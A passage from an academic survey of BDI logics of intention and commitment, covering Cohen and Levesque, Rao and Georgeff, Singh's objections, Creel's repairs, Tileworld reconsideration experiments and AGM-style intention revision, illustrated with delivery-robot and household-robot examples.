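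Rao and Georgeff also claim to avoid "all variations" of the side-effect problem, which is too strong. The dentist fills the tooth in both g1 and g2, so in both it is true that he fills it or pulls it, and she therefore intends that he fill it or pull it. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that goals and intentions in their logic are closed under implication. An agent also intends every logical truth, such as that her tooth either has a filling or does not.

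### A list of what the agent intends

Konolige and Pollack trace these difficulties to the use of normal modal logics, in which an operator applies to whatever is true throughout some set of worlds. They think such logics suit belief but not intention. In their alternative, each statement corresponds to the set of possible futures in which it is true. A list of such sets represents the agent's intentions more directly, and the agent intends a statement only if the statement's set is identical to one on the list.

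The patient's list contains the set of possible futures in which the dentist fills her tooth. Some of those futures are painless, and they belong to the set even though she does not believe any of them will come about. The futures in which she is in pain form a different set, which excludes the painless fillings and includes, say, futures in which she breaks a leg. That set is not on her list, so she does not intend the pain, even if she never doubts that it will come. The futures in which the dentist fills or pulls the tooth form a larger set, which is not on her list either. The account therefore handles both kinds of side effect.

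Beliefs still limit what the agent can intend. Konolige and Pollack require that all its intentions succeed together in at least one future it believes possible.

Two statements that are true in exactly the same futures still count as one intention. If the patient intends to have her tooth filled, she also intends to have it filled on a day when it either rains or does not. This is much less odd than intending pain. A bigger problem is that Konolige and Pollack's account explains less than Cohen and Levesque's, which tried to derive an agent's intentions from its beliefs and choices. Konolige and Pollack's list is more like the store of intentions in IRMA. An intention is on the list because the agent has adopted it, and the designer has to supply the process for adopting it.

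### Helmut Kohl on Mount Everest

Munindar Singh raised three further objections in *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions* (1992). Creel quotes them at length in the 2005 thesis and proposes repairs. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger published a modified version of these repairs in 2007.

The first objection concerns the theorem that links persistent goals with results. Singh supposes that he has a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. He also supposes that he is always right when he believes Kohl is there, and that he never comes to believe the ascent is impossible. The theorem then implies that Kohl will get to the top, even if neither man tries to bring this about and Kohl doesn't know about the goal.

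The theorem does not imply that wishing for something makes it happen. If Kohl never climbs the mountain, Singh never believes that Kohl has reached the top, because Singh is right about such things. He also never believes that it is impossible, so if his goal is persistent, he can never drop it. But Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody pursues a goal forever, so they have to conclude that Singh never had a persistent goal. Their theory therefore rules out someone who hopes for something all his life without ever believing that it has happened or is impossible.

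Singh blames that assumption. Cohen and Levesque meant it to exclude both endless procrastination and endless pursuit, but it does not require the agent to act before it stops pursuing a goal. He also notes that their theory has no fairness assumption, which would guarantee that an agent who keeps attempting an action eventually succeeds.

Creel's repair distinguishes a weak intention from a strong one:

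```
WEAK-INTEND2(x, p)  =  P-GOAL(x, ∃a DONE(x, a; p?))
INTEND2′(x, p)      =  ∃e [ WEAK-INTEND2(x, p) ∧ BEL(x, HAPPENS(x, e; p?)) ]
```

An agent weakly intends p if it is committed to having done something that ends with p true. It strongly intends p if, in addition, there is a particular action e such that the agent believes it is about to do e and that p will then be true. A new assumption, "no infinite deferral", connects the two. In the 2007 version, an agent with a persistent goal must at some point strongly intend it, unless the agent comes to think the goal impossible before dropping it. Under this assumption, Singh would at some point have to believe that he was about to get Kohl up the mountain.

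This supplies the missing step between wanting and acting, but it cannot remove the theorem, because adding an assumption to a logic never invalidates an existing theorem. Removing the theorem requires dropping the old assumption, and the two versions differ on whether they do so. The thesis replaces the old assumption with a narrower one, that agents eventually stop weakly intending any given thing. The 2007 paper "also" adopts the new assumption, without clearly giving up the old one. If both assumptions remain, the logic still implies that Kohl reaches the summit.

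The 2007 version also applies to too many goals. At midnight, the delivery robot has a persistent goal that it will be light, and it never comes to think this impossible. Under the new assumption, it must therefore at some point strongly intend daylight. It can do so by committing to having done something that ends in daylight and expecting to be rolling down a corridor when the sun comes up. The logic has no causal links, so it cannot express the difference between rolling *until* it is light and *making* it light. The thesis improves on this by applying the assumption only to goals that the agent already weakly intends to bring about.

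Rao and Georgeff had noticed a similar gap in their own logic. They prove that, given certain rules for keeping intentions, an agent will come to believe it has achieved what it intends, but they admit that the proof holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They do have an axiom that connects intention with action, under which an agent that intends to do a single basic action next will do it, whether successfully or not. A thief who tries to rob a bank and fails has done something different from both a thief who succeeds and one who never tries.

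Rao and Georgeff bring the agent's actions into the argument with a further theorem. It covers an agent that acts only intentionally, does not lose its beliefs about reaching its goal as it acts, and keeps its intention as long as it believes success is possible. Such an agent will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are also true, it will have succeeded. However, Rao and Georgeff expect beliefs to survive in this way only "in a world free of surprises". Creel's agents need only be right at the moment when they believe they are about to succeed. That condition is safer, but it makes the guarantee of success nearly circular.

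### Ringing the bell twice

The robot has rung the bell of Room 12 on purpose, nobody has come to the door, and it wants to ring again. According to Singh's second objection, it can't intend to do so under INTEND1. The definition makes the intention a persistent goal of having rung the bell knowingly, and a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is false now. But the robot knows that it has just rung the bell knowingly.

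The restriction is narrow, because DONE covers only what has *just* happened. If the robot rolls back a little first, it can intend to ring again. It could also have intended from the start to ring twice, since after one ring it has not yet done that. But Cohen and Levesque claimed that an agent that intends to do a and then b also intends to do a. Singh's example refutes this claim, because an agent that has just done a can intend the sequence but cannot intend its first step.

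Creel answers that agents do things for the sake of outcomes, and that the outcome differs each time. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice wants a deeper cut the second time. Someone who sounds an alarm again wants to warn the people who are within earshot now, not those who were there a second ago. The revised definitions therefore attach an expected outcome, s, to the action:

```
WEAK-INTEND1(x, a)  =  ∃s P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, a; s¿))
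```

For a strong intention, x must also believe that it is about to do a with that same outcome.

Formulas in this logic cannot quantify over statements, so s stands for a set of possible worlds in which the outcome occurs. The new test, s¿, succeeds if the actual world is in that set.

This does not work in Creel's semantics, where a world is a complete history and whether it belongs to s does not depend on the time. The robot knows that it has just rung the bell. To be committed to ringing again with outcome s, it must believe that it has not just rung with outcome s, and therefore that the actual world is not in s. But it must also choose a world in which it later rings with outcome s, and that world is in s. By realism, the robot believes this world is possible, which contradicts its belief that the actual world is not in s. The robot therefore still cannot intend the second ring.

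The obvious correction is to let s contain pairs of a world and a time, so that an outcome can hold after the second ring but not after the first. But then "it is now 9:01" could count as an outcome, and the passage of time would be reason enough for the robot to ring again. To avoid this, the designer has to limit the outcomes to ones that matter to the agent.

Cohen and Levesque did not need the new machinery, because their language already includes statements of the time and allows an action to include a test. At 9:00, just after the first ring, a robot that knows the time can intend "ring the bell; it is 9:01?", because it has not just performed that action. Creel also observes that the problem would disappear if ringing at noon and ringing at 12:01 were different types of action, though the thesis does not require this.

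The objection arises because DONE refers to a type of action, not a particular performance of it. One can fix this without giving the agent a further purpose, so it doesn't follow, as Creel concludes, that agents should intend actions only for some effect and never for their own sake. People do hum tunes just to hum them, and they can intend to hum the same tune again.

### Coffee and tea

Singh's third case is an agent that runs a cafeteria. One customer orders coffee and another orders tea. For either order, the agent must pick up a cup, pour the drink and take the cup to the table. It picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, because the choice may depend on which drink is ready or whether someone is standing in front of the pot.

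This is a sensible way to work, but INTEND1 does not allow for it. The agent fulfils its intention to serve coffee only if it believes, before picking up the cup, that it is about to carry out the whole coffee sequence. It does not believe this, because it might pour tea instead. So when it puts the coffee on the table, its intention is still unfulfilled, and it remains committed to serving coffee again, this time with the right belief at the start.

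Singh concludes that an agent cannot maintain both intentions unless it knows in advance how their steps will fit together. Creel points out in a thesis that, although the agent can't fulfil both intentions by improvising, it can still have them, because it may choose futures in which it later serves each drink with the required belief.

Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending a result, INTEND2, already handles this case. Suppose the agent intends that there be coffee on the table. It must believe beforehand that some sequence of its actions will put it there, and its choices must not have ruled out the sequence it actually follows. A confident agent that has not yet decided what to pour meets both conditions. So Singh's objection counts against INTEND1, which concerns carrying out a particular sequence, but not against INTEND2.

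Creel again answers with the distinction between weak and strong intentions. While the order of the drinks is undecided, the agent weakly intends to serve both. Once it reaches the pots and settles on coffee, it strongly intends to serve coffee. Creel compares this with the philosopher John Searle's distinction between a prior intention, formed in advance, and an intention in action, which accompanies the movement.

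This works when the agent has merely not decided which drink to serve first, but it does not fully work when the steps for the two drinks are mixed together. In this logic, "a; b" means that b starts when a ends. Suppose the agent pours the coffee and then the tea before carrying either cup to a table. Pouring the tea comes between pouring the coffee and carrying it, so the agent has not done "pick up a cup, pour coffee, carry it" in the required sense. It does not fulfil even a weak intention to perform that sequence, although it does fulfil a weak intention that there be coffee on the table. The agent therefore has to intend results, which was already possible under INTEND2.

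The repair also brings back the accidents that the original definitions were meant to exclude. Weak intentions do not require the agent to know what it is doing, so a robot whose arm strikes the bell by chance may fulfil its weak intention to ring it. Creel concedes that Chisholm's nephew fulfils a weak intention by running over his uncle. The reply is that he had no strong intention to cause the accident, since he did not foresee it. But he may well have had a strong intention to kill his uncle when he started the car, if he was sure that he would arrive and shoot him dead. That strong intention commits him only to having done *something* that ends with his uncle dead, so the crash satisfies it. Cohen and Levesque's clause about what the agent had left open prevented this, and the revised definition has no equivalent.

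Strong intention is also too demanding. Creel says it requires what the agent thinks is a "sure-fire plan", one that fails in no possible future. A basketball player who throws from the halfway line, hoping to score but doubting that she will, does not strongly intend to score. Yet if she scores, most people would say she did what she intended. INTEND1 had a similar weakness, since an agent could fulfil such an intention only by acting in the belief that it would succeed.

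### A simpler logic, and agents that know too much

Herzig and Longin (2004) simplified the theory in *C&L Intention Revisited*. By Creel's account, they replaced Cohen and Levesque's quantified logic with a propositional one and redefined intention without mentioning actions. A propositional logic works only with whole statements, joined by words such as "and" and "not" and modified by operators such as BEL, whereas a quantified logic can also express "there is an event e after which the parcel is in Room 12". Their logic is sound and complete: a statement can be proved in it exactly when it is true in all its models. A researcher can therefore look for a proof of a supposed property of intention instead of reasoning about the models directly.

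Singh's problems with repeated and interleaved actions do not arise in this form if intention does not refer to actions. But a theory without actions also cannot express the requirement that the robot *knowingly* rang the bell, or that what the nephew did matched what he had in mind. Most of the detail in INTEND1 and INTEND2 was there to express such requirements. The simpler logic is easier to reason with, but it covers less of what an agent must do to fulfil an intention.

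None of Creel's repairs removes logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs. A logically omniscient agent that knew the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. The assumption makes some of the theory's results look stronger than they are. Cohen and Levesque's agents never hold two intentions whose conflict follows from what they believe, because they notice every such conflict at once. A real robot might plan two deliveries and need an hour of computing to discover that it cannot make both.

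Rao and Georgeff accept that their logic has the same problem. They mention the logician Brian Chellas's minimal models as a partial remedy, but keep the traditional semantics. Adopting minimal models would mean giving up the rules that close beliefs, goals and intentions under implication. Konolige and Pollack's list drops this closure for intention, though this does not by itself make an agent's beliefs more realistic. Singh and Nicholas Asher replaced possible worlds with a different kind of structure, taken from a theory of how people interpret discourse. According to Creel, their logic avoids omniscience altogether.

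Omniscience is a less serious problem for a programmer. Creel built a small test agent based on the revised theory, using rules that derive new facts from old ones. Unchecked, the rules would generate facts endlessly, so the program assigns each fact a cost and uses these costs to limit inference. The thesis calls this a "crude solution" to omniscience. However, the program models only one agent and one possible world, so it does not need to search alternative futures. The theory can guide the program's design, but the program's beliefs do not obey the theory's laws.

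### Why intention became a primitive

Most later BDI logics have followed Rao and Georgeff in taking intention as primitive instead of defining it. However, as Creel's thesis notes, every modal operator complicates a logic, and Cohen and Levesque need fewer of them because they define intention. Their definition also lets them derive properties of intention that a theory with a primitive operator has to add as axioms. Rao and Georgeff, for example, use separate axioms to ensure that an agent believes it has the intentions it has, and that it does not put them off forever.

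Cohen and Levesque's definition combines having an intention now with keeping it later, and the two are better kept apart. On their account, the robot that leaves its parcel for the cleaning job did not intend at nine to deliver it. It is more natural to say that it did intend to and then changed its mind too easily. Rao and Georgeff can say this because, in their theory, the robot's intended worlds at nine determine what it intends at nine, and a separate rule governs how long it keeps the intention. They describe this as shifting the emphasis from the definition of intention to the process of revising it.

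This separation also removes two of the earlier difficulties. The patient's intentions on Monday no longer depend on whether the dentist succeeds on Friday. The robot can also intend to ring the bell again, even if it believes it has just done so.

The designer must then decide how an agent handles its intentions when new work comes in, a choice that Cohen and Levesque had made in advance. Two robots with the same intentions at nine can treat them quite differently when the cleaning job arrives, and the meaning of INTEND does not determine which robot is behaving rationally. Singh argues in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that a theory of commitment has to explain which behavior is rational for agents with limited resources.

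## When an agent should keep, drop or reconsider an intention

Cohen and Levesque specify how committed an agent is by stating when it can drop a goal. On their definition, a delivery robot may stop partway up a ramp once it believes that the parcel has arrived or never will. The definition does not specify how often the robot should check, or whether it should spend time comparing the delivery with a cleaning job that has just come in. One robot might review its plans after every metre, and another might not review them until it reaches the door. Both can satisfy the definition, although the first may deliver the parcel late because it spends so much time reviewing, and the second may climb the whole ramp before finding that the door is blocked.

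Reconsidering an intention takes time, even when the agent ends up keeping it. So a designer has to decide what would justify giving up an intention, and also when the agent should spend time checking whether anything does.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff define three policies for keeping an intention. In their formulas, p U q ("p until q") means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. As before, "inevitable" means true on every branch of the future, and "optional" means true on at least one.

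```
J  =  INTEND(inevitable ◇φ)        the agent intends that φ will come about

blind:          J → inevitable( J U BEL(φ) )
single-minded:  J → inevitable( J U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)) )
open-minded:    J → inevitable( J U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)) )
```

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent can also give up once it no longer believes that success is an option. An open-minded agent, in Rao and Georgeff's sense, keeps the intention only as long as it is still a goal. (In BOID, "open-minded" describes an agent whose desires and obligations overrule its intentions.)

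Let φ be "the parcel is in Room 12", and suppose that three things happen on the way.

| Event | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaning job comes in, and the delivery is still a goal | keeps the intention | keeps it | keeps it |
| Room 12 cancels the order | keeps it | keeps it | can give up the goal, and the intention with it |
| The robot finds that Room 12 is walled up | keeps it | drops it | drops it, if it has not done so already |

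The table treats the policies as rules for a program. In the logic itself, they also restrict what an agent can believe and want. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that whatever it intends is achievable. The blind robot must keep its intention until it believes it has succeeded, so until then it must also believe that success is possible. The axioms therefore don't allow it to learn about the wall. Similarly, a single-minded robot must keep its intention to deliver the parcel while it thinks delivery is possible, and because its intentions must be among its goals, it must keep the goal too.

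Rao and Georgeff assume that no intention lasts forever, which guarantees that the blind robot will eventually believe it has delivered the parcel. The single-minded robot will also come to believe this if, until then, it keeps believing that delivery is possible. The open-minded robot will do so if it keeps delivery as a goal until then. Rao and Georgeff point out that an agent cannot enforce these conditions; the robot cannot, for example, stop someone from building a wall.

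An agent can also mix these policies. Rao and Georgeff describe one that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Such a robot can give up the delivery, but as long as it still wants to make the delivery, it does not reconsider whether to take the lift or the ramp.

For agents whose beliefs are true, they match Cohen and Levesque's absolute commitment to the single-minded policy and relativised commitment to the open-minded one. The second match is loose because an agent with a relativised commitment must disbelieve one particular reason before it can stop, whereas an open-minded agent's goal may lapse for any reason.

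The cleaning job makes no difference to any of the three robots as long as the delivery remains a goal. The open-minded robot might want to reconsider whether the delivery should remain a goal, but its policy includes no rule for when to do so. Rao and Georgeff offer their policies as a foundation for a more detailed analysis of reconsideration, which they leave to later work.

### Commitment as a budget

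Singh argued in 1991 that Cohen and Levesque had made commitment too rigid, and also empty once one asks what could justify it. Someone who is committed to being at the airport at six will try more than once to get a taxi, and if none stops, she might walk to a better spot, rent a car or ask a friend for a lift. Because she is committed, she also won't spend all day wondering whether to go to a café that evening instead. But a commitment that led her to hijack a bus would be too strong. Singh wants a notion of commitment that makes agents persist under ordinary circumstances, but doesn't make them do whatever it takes to succeed.

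His example of excessive persistence is Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realizes that he does not want to suffer through the training. An absolute commitment still holds him to his plan, because he hasn't been to Mars and does not believe that he never will. Making the commitment relative to his reason for going does not help, because he still wants to appear in the history books as a pioneer of interplanetary travel. A designer could add "and the training is bearable" to that reason, but would then have to foresee everything that might reasonably change Joe's mind.

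Singh then tries to loosen the conditions. Joe might drop the intention when success would take too much effort, not just when it is impossible. He might also drop it when the result would come about without significant effort on his part, not just when he has already achieved it. These conditions, and Cohen and Levesque's stricter ones, look like cases of a single maxim: intend something as long as it is useful to do so. Singh calls this maxim a tautology. An agent following it would have to work out at every moment whether each intention still had a positive expected value. But an agent that does this has no use for intentions, which were supposed to make such constant recalculation unnecessary.

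This argument is stronger against the loosened version than against the original. Checking whether a parcel has arrived takes much less work than estimating the value of delivering it, so a robot could follow Cohen and Levesque's conditions without constantly deliberating. A designer could also justify those conditions by calculating how well they work on average, without requiring the robot to repeat the calculation. Bratman defends habits of reconsideration in a similar way. But Cohen and Levesque do not offer such a calculation, and Joe's case suggests that their conditions would not always do well by that measure.

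In Singh's alternative, commitment comes in degrees:

```
Intends(x, p)  =  for some c > 0, Commits(x, p, c)
```

The number c measures how much effort the agent is willing to put into achieving p. An agent either has an intention or does not, but its commitment varies in degree. Ideally, c equals the value the agent expects from the intention when adopting it. The agent then need not reconsider until it has put in well over that much effort or tried every low-effort, safe means it knows. It can then drop the intention or renew it with a new allotment of effort. Singh calls this *conative entrenchment*, or how deeply an intention is embedded among the agent's motives.

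Suppose the delivery is worth ten units of effort to the robot, and each attempt to climb the slippery ramp takes three. After four failed attempts, the robot has used twelve units, so it should reconsider. It also should not use twelve units to get the lift repaired, because Singh's theory implies that a rational agent is never more committed to its means than to its ends.

Unlike the three policies, the budget sets a time for the robot to reconsider, but that time depends only on how much the robot has spent. If Room 12 cancels the order when the robot has used two units, the budget gives the robot no reason to reconsider. Singh also doesn't describe how the robot should deliberate once it stops, because his theory covers only the periods between deliberations.

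### Does rationality require persistence at all?

Singh assumes that agents with limited time should commit themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational simply to give up an intention. Rudy-Hiller (2020) sets out the main positions in *In defense of a strong persistence requirement on intention*. Bratman holds that it is irrational to abandon an intention except for an alternative that one's reasons support better. At the other extreme, Sergio Tenenbaum denies any requirement to persist. John Broome, Luca Ferrero and Sarah Paul defend requirements of varying strictness, and agree that Bratman's is too strong.

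The test case is a choice between options that the agent cannot rank, even as equally good. Suppose the traveller in San Francisco could fly home or take a slow train through the mountains. Flying would give her an extra day with her husband, while the train is a journey she has always wanted to make, and she cannot say that either is better. She decides on the train. The next day, having learnt nothing new, she decides to fly instead.

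Bratman's requirement makes this change irrational, since her reasons do not favor the flight over the train. If Tenenbaum is right, she has done nothing wrong just by changing her mind. She might change it so often that she never gets home, but someone who rejects the requirement can say that her reasons for getting home already count against that. The dispute is about whether it is a mistake to switch once when switching does no harm.

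A requirement that could make it one must connect her state of mind at different times. If she intended to take both the flight and the train, her intentions would conflict at a single time. But when she intends on Monday to take the train and on Tuesday to take the flight, there may be nothing wrong with her intentions on either day alone. del Corral (2015), in *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments*, finds Broome's account of what rationality requires at one time compelling, but questions some of the assumptions behind his requirements across time.

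Rudy-Hiller agrees with Bratman's conclusion but thinks his argument for it is defective, and replaces it with a *constitutivist* argument, which derives a norm from what an activity involves. The argument is made from the agent's first-person perspective and is meant to show her the kind of commitment she makes when she decides between options she cannot rank. If her reasons did not settle the matter, only her decision can have settled it, and she undoes that by treating the question as still open. A sceptic can reply that she may have meant to decide only provisionally, so the argument depends on whether such a provisional choice is really a decision.

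Unlike Cohen and Levesque's definition, Bratman's requirement lets the robot abandon the delivery for a cleaning job that its reasons favour. But it includes no rule for when the robot should compare the two jobs. A robot that never compares them will never abandon the delivery for a worse job, so it satisfies the requirement no matter how many better jobs it misses.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

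How often an agent should reconsider its intentions also depends on its surroundings. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified form of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had designed for comparing agents. Holes appear in the grid and later disappear, and obstacles block some squares. In the original Tileworld the agent had to push tiles into the holes, but Kinny and Georgeff removed the tiles, so their agent scores points by reaching a hole before it disappears.

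The agent chose a hole, planned a route and moved one square at a time. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before planning again, a *cautious* agent planned again after every step, and others fell in between. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the grid changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long planning took. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved.

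Bold agents did well when the grid changed slowly, because the hole they had chosen was usually still there when they arrived and they had wasted no time replanning the same route. When the grid changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because bold ones kept walking towards holes that had disappeared. Quick planning also favoured caution because each review took little time, while slow planning favoured boldness.

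Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that were bold by default but planned again when something relevant happened, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one opening. These triggers, which serve the same function as the filter override in IRMA, made the bold agent more effective.

The experiments separate two questions that the commitment policies treat as one: what should make an agent drop an intention, and when the agent should check for it. A bold agent may have a sensible policy for dropping intentions but apply it too late. It may be willing to give up a hole that it believes has gone, which makes it single-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense, but it still walks to the empty square if it does not take account of the change until its plan is finished.

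Tileworld was simple even by the standards of 1991. The agent pursued one kind of goal and did not have to explore to find the holes. The results support comparing policies within a given environment, but they do not show how often a delivery robot should reconsider its intentions.

Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge returned to Tileworld about a decade later. In *Intention Reconsideration in Complex Environments* (2000), they also varied how much of the grid the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), they let the agent decide whether to act or deliberate by comparing the estimated benefit of each, instead of fixing the rate of reconsideration in advance. In their trials, this agent did better than agents with a fixed policy.

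This method treats deliberation as an action the agent can choose, an idea that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had developed and that Rao and Georgeff mention in their 1991 paper. The estimate has to be quick and rough, because if it took as long as the deliberation itself, the robot would first have to decide whether the estimate was worth making.

### Intentions in a database

When an agent reconsiders its plans, or learns something that upsets them, it has to work out which intentions to keep. van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, introduce the problem with a household robot called Bobby. The first Bobby sets off to buy beer, turns back when someone tells it to clean the house, and stops cleaning when a friend asks it to clear snow off a car. After a software update, Bobby keeps its commitments but leaves each one until the last moment, so an open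 bridge on the way to the shop prevents it from making dinner. A third version plans to shop at two and cook at six, but at noon someone tells it to clean the house, which takes three hours, and it again fails to make dinner.

The definitions of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff require an agent to achieve its goal eventually. Bobby's owners also need Bobby to act at particular times and to notice when one commitment interferes with another.

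Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge proposed rules for revising intentions together with beliefs in *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* (2007). According to van Zee and colleagues, their system represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately and adds a module for practical reasoning. Its rules operate mainly on the formulas that the agent stores. In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), Yoav Shoham suggested treating intention revision as a database management problem. A planner, or some other reasoner, decides what the agent should do and sends its decisions to a database of beliefs and intentions. The database keeps its contents consistent as new entries arrive.

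Shoham's approach treats the conditions and results of an action differently. If Bobby intends to buy food, the database adds the belief that Bobby will have food afterwards, so the planner can plan a meal. The database requires only that Bobby not believe it has too little money for the purchase, without adding the belief that it has enough. Bobby can then assume it has enough until it learns otherwise.

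van Zee and colleagues build this into a logic with numbered times. An intention is a pair (a, t), an action and the time for doing it, and the agent can intend at most one action for each time. Its *strong beliefs* concern what is possible or inevitable from the present moment, however it chooses to act. Its *weak beliefs* are everything that follows when one adds the assumption that it will do what it intends:

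```
WB(SB, I)  =  all consequences of SB together with do(a)_t for each (a, t) in I
```

SB is the set of strong beliefs and I is the set of intentions. Distinguishing strong from weak beliefs gives another answer to the Little Nell problem. Dudley's confidence that his plan will save Nell is only a weak belief. The planner uses strong beliefs, which still allow for a future in which the train crushes her, so adopting the plan does not remove the reason for it.

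### The coherence condition

Bobby can have enough money for food and enough for cleaning equipment without having enough for both. The logic therefore has preconditions for whole sequences of actions. For example, pre(food, equip)₀ is the condition for buying food at time 0 and equipment at time 1. To check whether a set of intentions is coherent, one lists the intended actions in order and allows any available action to fill the gaps. If Bobby intends to buy food at 0 and cook at 2, the formula is:

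```
Cohere(I)  =  ◇₀ ( pre(food, x, cook)₀ for some action x )
```

Here ◇₀ means "possible at time 0". Beliefs and intentions are coherent if the strong beliefs do not imply that Cohere(I) is false, which means the agent must not believe that its intentions are jointly impossible. The agent doesn't need to know yet what x will be, so its plans can be partial.

van Zee and colleagues prove that if an agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent, then its weak beliefs are consistent. The converse fails, but the example they give for this does not work. In it, Bobby strongly believes that no future contains both purchases and yet intends to make both. Its weak beliefs then say that it will make both purchases, which contradicts the strong belief, so they are not consistent after all.

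A better example is an agent whose strong beliefs rule out the precondition for making both purchases, but not a future in which it makes both. The logic permits this because it treats preconditions as sufficient for an action, not necessary. Such an agent can consistently believe that it will make both purchases and still fail the coherence test. For the same reason, Bobby can believe that it will buy the food without being able to deduce that it has the money. The rule prevents wishful thinking, but it also blocks an inference that most people would make.

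### How a revision works

The theory of revision extends the AGM theory of belief change, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. AGM states rules, or postulates, that a rational agent should follow when it accepts new information that may conflict with what it believes. van Zee and colleagues revise a database with a new belief φ and a new intention i, either of which may be empty. They revise the strong beliefs first, without looking at the intentions, so Bobby cannot refuse to believe that it is short of money just because it intends to go shopping. Then they revise the intentions in the light of the new beliefs. If I is the old set of intentions and I′ the new one, five postulates apply:

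- **P1.** I′ is coherent with the revised beliefs.
- **P2.** If i is coherent with those beliefs on its own, then I′ contains i.
- **P3.** If i and all the old intentions are coherent together, then I′ contains them all.
- **P4.** I′ contains nothing except i and old intentions.
- **P5.** I′ is as large as possible, in that restoring any discarded intention would make it incoherent.

The main theorem is that a revision method satisfies these postulates and the AGM ones exactly when one can represent it by an ordering of possible situations for each set of beliefs and a selection function γ for each set of intentions.

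```
situations allowed by the new beliefs  =  the situations lowest in the ordering where φ is true
I′                                     =  γ_I( those situations, i )
```

The ordering ranks situations by how plausible the agent finds them, given its old beliefs. A situation is a whole tree of possible futures, cut off at some time t. Without the cut-off, no single formula could in general express everything the agent believes, because time in this logic has no end. When the agent learns φ, it moves to the most plausible situations in which φ is true. The selection function then determines which intentions it keeps.

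A designer can learn more from the theorem about beliefs than about intentions. Its conditions on γ restate the five postulates, so it does not explain why an agent should keep one intention and not another.

For example, an agent called Bobby at first believes it can afford both food and cleaning equipment, and it intends to buy the food at time 0 and the equipment at time 1. Each possibility has a rank that measures how implausible it is, and Bobby believes whatever is true in the possibilities ranked 0.

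| What Bobby can afford | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Either one, but not both | 1 | 0 |
| Only the cheaper one | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 3 | 2 |

Bobby now learns that it cannot afford both. The most plausible remaining possibility has rank 1, so every possibility that fits the new information moves down by 1, and the one that does not fit moves up by 1. Bobby now believes that it can afford either purchase but not both.

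Each of Bobby's two intentions is still possible, but they are no longer coherent together. P1 requires Bobby to drop at least one, and P5 requires it to keep the other. The postulates allow it to keep either. Van Zee and colleagues describe a method that goes through the old intentions in order of time and keeps each one that is coherent with those already kept. Under this method, Bobby keeps the intention to buy food and drops the intention to buy equipment, along with the weak belief that it will have equipment afterwards.

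The same method would keep the sweets if Bobby had planned to buy sweets at nine and medicine at ten, so its choice of food doesn't depend on food being the better purchase. A designer can choose a selection function that puts important intentions first, but the theory doesn't determine which intentions are important.

The result can also depend on whether the agent revises its beliefs and intentions together or one after the other. Suppose someone intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. She learns that she can't eat after the dentist, and decides to see a film at the time she had set aside for the meal. If she makes both changes together, P5 requires her to keep the dentist and add the film. If she first revises only her beliefs, the postulates allow her to keep the meal and drop the dentist. The film then replaces the meal, so she has dropped the dentist unnecessarily.

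### What the database leaves to the planner

P2 gives a new intention priority over all the old ones, which seems to contradict Bratman's view that existing intentions screen out conflicting options. Van Zee and colleagues assume that an intention reaches the database only after the agent has committed to it, so the planner has to do the screening. If the planner accepted every request, Bobby would still never bring home the beer, even though its remaining intentions would be coherent after each interruption.

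The third Bobby shows that revision can drop an intention but can't reschedule it. Suppose its day is divided into hours, and it intends to shop at two and cook at six when it is ordered to clean from noon until three. Adding the last hour of cleaning removes the intention to shop. Bobby keeps the intention to cook as long as it thinks it could still buy food at three or four, because the coherence test allows any action in hours with nothing planned. But P4 prevents the database from moving the shopping trip to three o'clock, so the planner has to do it. If the planner doesn't, Bobby can keep a coherent intention to cook until the shops close. Bratman's means-end coherence is stricter because it requires an agent to work out the necessary steps in time.

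An agent can only keep or drop an intention of the form (a, t) as a whole. Ortiz and Hunsberger, in *On the Revision of Dynamic Intention Structures*, allow an agent to change part of one. Their example is Adam, who intends to get a car for a trip by renting it, then picks a particular car, and later decides to borrow one instead. Deleting his intention to rent and adding an intention to borrow would lose the information that both were ways of getting a car. So Ortiz and Hunsberger break each intention into separate statements about the action, its time, its method and the objects involved, linked by a common label.

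When a new intention conflicts with an old one, their procedure starts with the new intention and adds back as much of the old one as it can. It tries to restore the structure of the old plan first and the choice of particular objects last. If Adam has promised Car39 to his children for moving furniture and then decides to take it on his trip, the children's plan survives and only the choice of car has to change.

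Coherence also does not distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of carrying out a plan. In another of van Zee and colleagues' examples, Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and then adopts the intention to buy equipment at time 2. It has money for only one, but it could rob a bank at time 1. The coherence test allows any action in the gap, so both intentions stay. If the robbery is the only way to make both purchases, Bobby's weak beliefs now include the prediction that it will rob the bank, although it never intended to.

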